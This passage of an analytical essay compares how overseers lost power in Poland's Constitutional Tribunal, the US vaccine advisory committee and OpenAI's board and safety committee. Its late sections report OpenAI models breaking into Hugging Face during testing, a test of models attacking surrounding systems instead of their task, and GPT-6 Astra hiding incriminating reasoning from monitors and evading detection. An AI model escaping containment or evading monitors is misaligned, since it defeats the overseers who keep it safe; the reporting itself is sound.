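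In this case the evidence points to replacement more than fear. The government chose new judges who broadly shared its outlook, and no Tribunal judge needed to vote against their own convictions. After Law and Justice lost power in December 2023, the Tribunal repeatedly ruled against the new government, which stopped publishing its rulings. This fits the replacement explanation, because judges who merely gave way to whoever was in power would have changed sides.

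### The US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Insurers' duty to pay for a vaccine depends partly on the committee's recommendations, though it cannot forbid anything. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and began appointing replacements.

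Kennedy justified the dismissals by calling the old committee little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine. The committee often voted unanimously, as in June 2024, when it recommended updated Covid vaccines 11 to 0, but it was not a rubber stamp. In September 2021 it voted 9 to 6 against Covid boosters for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus, even though the Biden administration wanted boosters for most adults. The CDC's director overruled the committee within hours.

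The new members disagreed with one another more openly than one might expect of people whom a single official had just picked.

| Date | Question before the new committee | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Recommend only flu vaccines without the preservative thimerosal | 5–1, one abstention |
| September 2025 | Stop recommending the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four | 8–3, one abstention |
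| September 2025 | Leave Covid vaccination to individual decision | 12–0 |
| September 2025 | Urge states to require a prescription for Covid vaccines | 6–6, failed on the chair's vote |
| December 2025 | End the general recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B | 8–3 |

The committee postponed its September vote on hepatitis B after members questioned the proposal. Cody Meissner, a paediatrician whom Kennedy had appointed, voted against both the flu and the hepatitis B changes. Members therefore still dissented, but they never stopped a change that Kennedy is known to have strongly wanted. The failed motion on prescriptions is the closest case, but it is not clear how much he cared about it.

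These votes cannot show whether the new committee was more or less independent than the old one. The old members usually decided whether to recommend new vaccines, while the new ones decided whether to withdraw existing advice. A divided vote on withdrawing advice may mean that the proposal was more controversial rather than that the committee was more independent. Kennedy also removed every member at once, whatever they had argued, so the effect of losing particular dissenters cannot be separated from the effect of adding people with different views.

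Kennedy may also have had little need for the committee's approval. In May 2025, before the dismissals, he announced without consulting it that the CDC would stop recommending Covid vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children. In the sharply critical commentary *Trump Attempts To EO America Into Mimicking Denmark’s Vaccination Schedules*, Geigner (2026) points out that nothing indicated that this decision had come from the new committee. If it had not, Kennedy bypassed his own appointees as well as their predecessors.

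*US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) describes the order that Judge Brian Murphy made on 16 March 2026, after the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. Federal law requires advisory committees to be balanced, but Murphy concluded that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He barred 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cut to the childhood vaccine schedule.

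The administration appealed only the ban on the 13 members, so it gave up defending the votes. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order had left the committee unable to meet. According to Raymond, the committee had by then cancelled two meetings and lacked the quorum to recommend flu shots and other vaccines. The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, questioned whether Murphy had explained why he could legally block the appointees. In November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) still described the damage as unrepaired.

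Both governments chose more sympathetic replacements, but the Polish judges kept issuing rulings for years, while the American committee lost its votes within nine months. One likely reason is that an outside court could examine how Kennedy had chosen his members. In Poland, the court that would normally have settled such a question was the Tribunal itself, which upheld the status of its own disputed judges in 2017. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in May 2021 that a panel including one of them was not a tribunal established by law, but it could not remove him.

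The administration continued its campaign after Murphy's order. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump responded in June 2026 with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children. He did not need a committee vote to sign it.

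## OpenAI's board before and after November 2023

Governments in Poland and the United States replaced overseers who obstructed them. At OpenAI, the overseers acted first when four of the company's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within five days, he had his job back and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

Early accounts of that week relied heavily on anonymous sources. Sworn testimony now covers much of the story, because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. Several of the people involved gave depositions before the trial, and in spring 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, watched recordings of some of this testimony.

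Although the witnesses testified under oath, the court did not decide which of them to believe about the 2023 dismissal. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine advisory jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding on 18 May. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS News' *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

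### What the board could do and what it knew

In 2023, two years before OpenAI restructured, a nonprofit wholly controlled its commercial company. Salib (2024) explains in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, a Lawfare essay, that the nonprofit's directors could hire and fire the chief executive. They could also declare that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as smart as a human, after which Microsoft and other partners would have no further right to its technology. Most directors had no financial stake in the company, and their main duty was to make AGI safe, whatever the effect on profits.

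A nonprofit has no shareholders, so only other directors could vote a member off OpenAI's board.

The board had broad powers but was poorly informed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who became a director in 2021, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her because she was used to the board not being very informed. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, also report that Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis is close to Musk, whose lawyers called her as a witness, but she and Toner agree on this point. The board could not refuse a release it had not been told about, so its oversight was already flawed before any directors left.

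### From nine directors to six

Three directors left during 2023: Zilis; Reid Hoffman, an investor who had co-founded a rival AI company, Inflection; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who ran for president. Six remained. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Toner; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

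These departures made it easier to act against Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of 1 October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left in quick succession for different reasons. Four votes were enough on a board of six, but a board of nine would have required five. Unlike the change in numbers in 1648, which gave the army the result it wanted, this one gave the overseers a chance to act.

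The remaining directors could not agree on how to fill the empty seats. According to depositions unsealed before the trial and excerpted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, the board had considered four AI safety specialists: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds, and contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a safety expert. This resembles the bargaining over vacancies in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, except that Altman's success with ChatGPT brought him a stalemate rather than a friendlier board.

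He also suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate. The independent directors could therefore still stop him when they knew what he was planning.

### The attempts to remove D'Angelo and Toner

According to Toner, D'Angelo was the first director Altman tried to move off the board. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora sold access to other companies' language models through its product Poe. The board had recently discussed this kind of conflict in detail and had drawn the line at companies that trained their own advanced models, which Quora did not do. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave another reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer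 and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone removed him. She later learned that Altman had either not spoken to D'Angelo or had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active overseer after seeing an early demonstration of GPT-4.

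Altman's treatment of Hoffman, a friendlier director with a similar conflict, is one test of her suspicion. In October 2022 Altman told colleagues that Hoffman had made an "uncareful decision" in founding Inflection, a direct competitor, but he still called Hoffman generally a good board member. That looks like a double standard, since Hoffman's conflict was more serious under the board's own rule. But Hoffman left the board within months, so the comparison does not prove that Altman would have let him stay.

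The attempt to remove Toner from the board came in October 2023, after she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and that he supported it at least at one point. He could not remember the specifics, so his testimony does not show who raised the idea. McCauley's testimony suggests that Altman did. She agreed under oath that Altman had falsely claimed that she said Toner should obviously go, and that this was one of the board's reasons for dismissing him.

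McCauley's opinion would have mattered because removing Toner took four votes if all six directors voted. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who had sided with Altman over D'Angelo, would have made only three. Removing Toner and leaving her seat empty would still not have protected Altman, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could have outvoted him and Brockman three to two. He would have needed a friendly replacement to tie the board.

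It is harder to say whether Toner's dissent was the real objection. Sutskever, who was no ally of Altman's by then, thought publishing the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. Many companies would object to a director who publicly praised a competitor at their expense. But assessing how carefully OpenAI behaved was close to this board's central purpose.

### The vote to dismiss Altman

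Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever then discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever sent all three a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

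McCauley agreed under questioning that six matters had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's delay over adding a safety expert to the board.
- His statement that the safety board, an internal committee that reviewed releases, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- His failure to disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without that committee's review.
- His failure to tell the directors before the release of ChatGPT.
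- His alleged misrepresentation of her opinion of Toner.
- His alleged false claim that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the safety board's review.

Four of the six items on the list are about safety review or expertise. Much of what the directors thought Altman had misrepresented was whether OpenAI had followed its own safety procedures, so their distrust of him is hard to separate from their concern about safety.

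The evidence was weaker than the accusations suggested. Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He testified that he had not spoken to several of the people named in the memo because it had not occurred to him. He also said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

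Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The next day they announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair. He had not been at the meeting, and he resigned from the company that day. The first two directors to lose their places that week were therefore the two who ran the company, and the overseers had removed them.

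### How the decision came undone

The directors had chosen Murati as interim chief executive, and her support could have made the decision look legitimate. She did not tell her staff that she had supplied much of the evidence. Toner called her "remarkably passive" and said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind". By 20 November Murati was the first signatory of a letter calling on the directors to resign.

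Most of the company also signed the letter. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 of 700 employees on 20 November, and Field gives a later total of more than 750. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They also asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter. They wrote that the directors had shown themselves incompetent to oversee OpenAI, and they rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe.

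The staff's threat to quit was credible because they had somewhere to go. Microsoft had announced that morning that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there, and the signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Employees would also have given up much less by leaving together than by leaving alone, because their team would have stayed intact.

While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire the staff, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated in a text that paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. It is unclear whether Microsoft would have paid this. Employees had a great deal to lose if the company collapsed, though that does not prove they signed for the money.

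Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2023, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, negotiated alongside Altman. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new arrangement, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it did not work. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Her reading overstates Microsoft's power, since the company could not itself reverse the dismissal. Stokel-Walker also describes huge pressure from investors in general.

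The directors looked for alternatives. On the first weekend, Toner told them about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. But Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch.

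Some of the pressure fell on individual directors. According to Fortune (2023), Toner told the Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI lawyer tried to push her into reversing her decision. In a meeting with the directors, executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He disagreed, signed the employees' letter and withdrew his support for the dismissal. He said in his deposition that he did so because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed".

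After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three remaining directors could still have outvoted him, since Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board. They had the legal right to keep their seats and leave Altman out. But they would then have governed a company with few employees, while much of its former staff continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

### Who left and who stayed

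OpenAI announced an agreement late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back at first. Taylor chaired a new three-member board with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

| Director | Vote on the dismissal | Position under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Took no part | Chief executive, off the board |
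| Brockman | Took no part | President, off the board |
| D'Angelo | In favour | Stayed on the board |
| Sutskever | In favour, then changed sides | Left the board |
| Toner | In favour | Left the board |
| McCauley | In favour | Left the board |

Altman would probably not have kept D'Angelo if he had been free to choose. He had tried to remove D'Angelo in April, and D'Angelo had just voted to dismiss him. Sutskever lost his seat even though he had switched to supporting Altman. Directors were trading seats for an agreement, and the outcome did not simply punish Altman's opponents.

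Even so, all three directors were removed in the sense that they were pressed to resign. Sutskever testified that the board "agreed to resign", while Zilis spoke of directors whom others had "expelled", and both descriptions are partly true.

McCauley doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him for the board earlier that year. She recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance and many connections with Altman as a concern at the time. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

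### The case that overseers lost their seats for using their power

McCauley told the jury that the nonprofit structure could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. She expected the stakes for safety to get much higher. On this view, the directors could not wait to block a dangerous release, because they might not hear about it in time. Their remedy was to change the chief executive, and when they used it they lost their seats. In an essay for The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded that AI companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

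David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert on nonprofits, supported part of this argument. He said a nonprofit's board may fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The court never tested that assumption.

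Salib thinks that in November 2023 one could still have seen the dispute as ordinary corporate politics. He changed his view in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team they had led, which worked on controlling very advanced AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Salib argues that people who feared AI and worked at the leading company would not leave unless it had stopped taking the danger seriously.

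Leike's statement is strong evidence of how one insider saw the company. Sutskever's departure supports Salib's argument less than it seemed to at the time, because Sutskever later testified that he left to pursue "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. But he also testified that he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers, so he had reasons to be tactful.

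### The case that the board failed and others properly replaced it

People can accept the opposing case and still fault Altman. Murati told the jury that he had created chaos and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said problems with him continued after he returned. Yet she had wanted him back, because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the directors had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

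The directors themselves did not present Altman's dismissal as a dispute over safety. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust. When Shear took over as interim chief executive, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. He also wrote that the board had handled the process and communications very badly. The directors had appointed Shear, so he had little reason to side with Altman against them.

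After the settlement, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, without making a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), that the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed. He also said that its concerns had not been about product safety or security. When Toner and McCauley published their essay, he and Summers replied in The Economist that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman.

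The firm also concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is less damaging to the old board than it sounds, because a board with discretion may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to. Directors who can no longer believe what their chief executive tells them have an ordinary reason to dismiss him.

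Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions, because OpenAI never published the full report. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) points out that the company did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The directors who received the findings also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. These facts don't make the findings wrong, and Murati and Sutskever have since confirmed under oath that the process was poor. But the distinction between trust and safety is hard to reconcile with McCauley's list.

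Both accounts can be largely right. The directors lost their seats because they had dismissed Altman, and they could not defend the dismissal because they had prepared it badly. It is unclear whether better preparation would have saved them. If they had published examples and secured Murati's public support, fewer employees might have signed the open letter. But the directors would still have faced employees who held valuable shares and an investor ready to hire those employees.

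### Who held the army's place

In 1648 the army wanted the decision reversed and had the force to reverse it. At OpenAI, the desire and the power to reverse the decision lay with different people. Altman was the one being overseen, but on 17 November he had neither a job nor a board vote. The employees had the power, and Microsoft greatly increased it by offering to hire them.

Employees have every right to resign, and their threat to do so, unlike soldiers at a door, gave the board evidence about its decision. When about 96% of a company's staff say in a letter that they will leave, the directors may have made a mistake, or at least have failed to explain themselves. The letter is weaker evidence about safety, because many signers had a financial interest in the outcome and knew little about the board's reasons.

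The directors also had something to bargain with, because only they could lawfully reinstate Altman. The deal they reached kept one of them on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it for the time being, and included an independent review. The MPs whom Pride turned away got nothing in return for their seats. The directors' advantage did not last long, since Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 when the review ended.

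Another difference is that a threat to resign works only on directors who want the company to survive. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and Toner's remark about the mission suggests that at least one of them would have accepted the company's collapse. Microsoft's offer weakened that position, because if the staff had moved to Microsoft, closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work that worried the directors.

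Altman also could not command this force as Ireton could command troops. Hundreds of people had to decide separately to sign, and they might decide differently in another dispute, for example if a board showed them that a chief executive had hidden a serious danger. But future directors cannot count on that, and they know that a majority of the board once used its strongest power and that most of its members were gone within a week.

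D'Angelo is the only director whose position on Altman's leadership is known both before and after the board changed. In November 2023 he signed Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 Taylor announced that the board, which still included D'Angelo, had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. D'Angelo may have found the review convincing, decided that dismissing Altman again would wreck the company, or feared for his own seat, but his vote doesn't show which.

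## OpenAI's safety committee since 2024

On 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI announced that its new board had formed a Safety and Security Committee of four directors: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (OpenAI, 2024). Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. It could advise Altman, the chief executive, but was badly placed to refuse him anything because he was one of its members. Sutskever and Leike had resigned earlier that month, and Fortune (2024) noted that Leike's criticisms could bring scrutiny of Altman's role.

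### How the committee gained its powers

Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer. OpenAI still listed Altman as a member when it announced Kolter's appointment.

In September, when the review ended, Kolter became chair, and Altman and Taylor left the committee. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new power a little more cautiously. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which still included Altman, and the company's leaders would brief it on safety tests of major models. It had already reviewed the test results for the o1 model, which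 OpenAI was then launching, but the announcement does not mention whether it asked for changes.

| Member | Time on the committee | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | May to September 2024, as chair | Yes |
| Sam Altman | May to September 2024 | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Joined May 2024 | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Joined May 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Joined June 2024 | Yes |
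| Zico Kolter | Joined summer 2024, chair since September 2024 | No |
| Paul Christiano | Joined September 2026 | No, but attends as a non-voting observer |

The last column matters because OpenAI has had two boards since October 2025. One runs the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the other runs the public benefit corporation that develops and sells the models. OpenAI had first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed the company to change the plan. They agreed not to object to the final version in return for commitments, several of which concern the safety committee. Much of the committee's current legal standing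 therefore comes from officials whom OpenAI could neither appoint nor remove.

### What it can require

The agreement with the California Attorney General gives the committee and its chair these powers:

- The committee reviews the safety and security processes that OpenAI uses to develop and deploy models.
- It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company.
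- It can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.
- Its chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and of that board's committees, and receives whatever information the company's directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about safety.

The committee's members and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and they may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. OpenAI cannot end the agreement by itself, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

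On paper, this gives the committee more protection than the directors had in 2023. But the agreement does not define "safety and security", and part of the committee's authority rests on a resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain (2026), by lawyers and advocates at two AI safety groups, asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon that year. Without a definition, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had the right to review it.

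As chair, Kolter has a right to the information managers give the company's directors, but no guarantee of hearing about something managers keep from both boards. A right to see the board's papers would not have helped Toner when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, because nobody had told the board beforehand.

### After the chief executive decides

The committee acts at the end of a process that managers run. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The committee can overrule a decision to release.

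It is not clear whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. The term "approval right" suggests that consent is required, and Kolter has spoken of a "final review" before release. If the committee can only object, it could let a model through without making a decision because its members were busy or badly informed.

Not For Private Gain points out that the framework was out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but the version in force in early September 2026 dated from April 2025. It did not mention that the company and the nonprofit now had separate boards, or that the committee could halt a release.

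In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. Not For Private Gain, however, considers the new document weaker than the old one, because it mostly covers models released to the public and does not commit OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous capability level. Before a release, the committee might be the only body able to hold OpenAI to the stricter promises that appear only in the older policy.

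### Who could remove its members

Neither the California agreement nor the commitments that Delaware published set out who appoints or removes the committee's members. The nonprofit's board presumably chooses them, since the committee is part of that board. The chair must be a director who does not sit on the company's board. Both states named Kolter as the first chair, but neither guaranteed that he would keep the job. Schuett and colleagues recommend that ethics boards have a rule against removing members for the substance of their decisions, but the published terms include no such rule.

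In early September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If a simple majority is enough, six of those nine could replace him as chair. Altman has one of the ten votes, so he could not do this alone.

The committee members who sit on both boards, D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone, could lose their company seats for helping to stop a profitable release. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the campaign Not For Private Gain explains that shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of them in any twelve months. But the threat looks remote. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring took effect, so if each share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed the removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. A removed director would also remain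 on the nonprofit's board.

Coles and colleagues count directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. Everyone on the committee except D'Angelo joined after Altman became chief executive. In their study, boards with many co-opted directors tended to supervise chief executives more loosely. That is a reason to examine the committee's record closely, though it cannot show how these particular members would vote.

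### Two requests for delay

When the attorneys general announced their agreements, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

On 12 May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had made two formal requests for a delay and many informal ones. He added that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

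Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee is independent. He was under oath, and as chair he knew what it had done. He was also a director of an organisation defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission, so he had a reason to present its oversight as effective. But his claim about two formal requests is specific, and other people at OpenAI would know if it were false.

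Kolter did not give the names of the models, the reasons for the requests or the length of the delays. Managers may have raised no objection because they accept that the committee has the last word, or because the requests barely affected their plans. A company can easily wait another week for test results if it was not quite ready to launch anyway. Waiting three months while a competitor releases a similar product would be much harder, and managers who agreed to that without arguing would be showing real respect for the committee. An account of a dispute that the committee won would have been stronger evidence of its authority than Kolter's report that there had been no disputes.

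The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones, as with the surveillance court's draft applications. But a request for more data can also be routine, since any careful reviewer will sometimes make one.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Kolter testified before the two hardest release decisions OpenAI is known to have faced since the restructuring. Both came in September 2026.

The first concerned GPT-6 Astra. In August OpenAI found that the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and on the 18th it announced a pause in some of its model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He presented the pause as management keeping its own promise.

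OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirms that Astra had reached the level the company calls Critical in cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and believed they now reduced the risk enough for a release. It released the model on 3 September.

Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, mentions the committee. Сизов (2026), citing a TechCrunch report in the Ukrainian article *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. If that is right, the committee must have approved this release or at least allowed it. The two announcements do not show whether it voted, set conditions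 or caused any of the delay.

A careful committee could have approved the release on the evidence OpenAI published. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the company's previous model. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. The previous model, run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra in none.

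But there were reasons to hesitate. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misconduct. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this and said that Astra broke safety rules less often overall.

The committee had little in the framework to measure the release against. OpenAI had never specified the safeguards a Critical model would need, because it had said it would update the policy before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then classified Astra as Critical without having made the update, although it had promised one on 18 August. Managers therefore judged the safeguards sufficient under a policy that did not yet specify what they should be. Any committee member who wanted to object lacked the kind of written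 standard that seems to have helped the lone judges in Cross and Tiller's study.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later in September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News attributes the decision to OpenAI, which leaves open whether the committee demanded it, agreed to it or only heard about it afterwards.

If managers had wanted to release the model and the committee stopped them, this would be the clearest example of its independence so far. Christiano had joined earlier that month, but the timing alone doesn't justify crediting him.

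### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff made several decisions that a safety committee might have wanted to review. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After a server crashed on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

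Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these decisions or about earlier failures to contain the models. The committee's remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have asked for stricter controls on testing. If managers kept it uninformed, it had the same problem as the 2023 board. If it knew and let the tests continue, it misjudged the danger or accepted the managers' assurances too easily.

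After the incident became public, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the company's investigation. According to Сизов's account of the TechCrunch report, published on 11 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety since then.

### A critic joins the committee

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee in September 2026. The old board had considered him for a seat in 2023 but could not agree on adding a safety expert. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he has agreed to withdraw from all matters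 involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano's public views make him an unlikely choice for a company that wants a quiet overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next year and a 15% risk in the next three, though he stresses that these figures are rough and subjective. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He writes that his joining the board is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify.

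An organization that filled vacancies among its overseers only with loyal supporters would hardly have picked him. The foundation cited his independence as a reason for appointing him, and wrote that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He was encouraged that the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders took these risks seriously.

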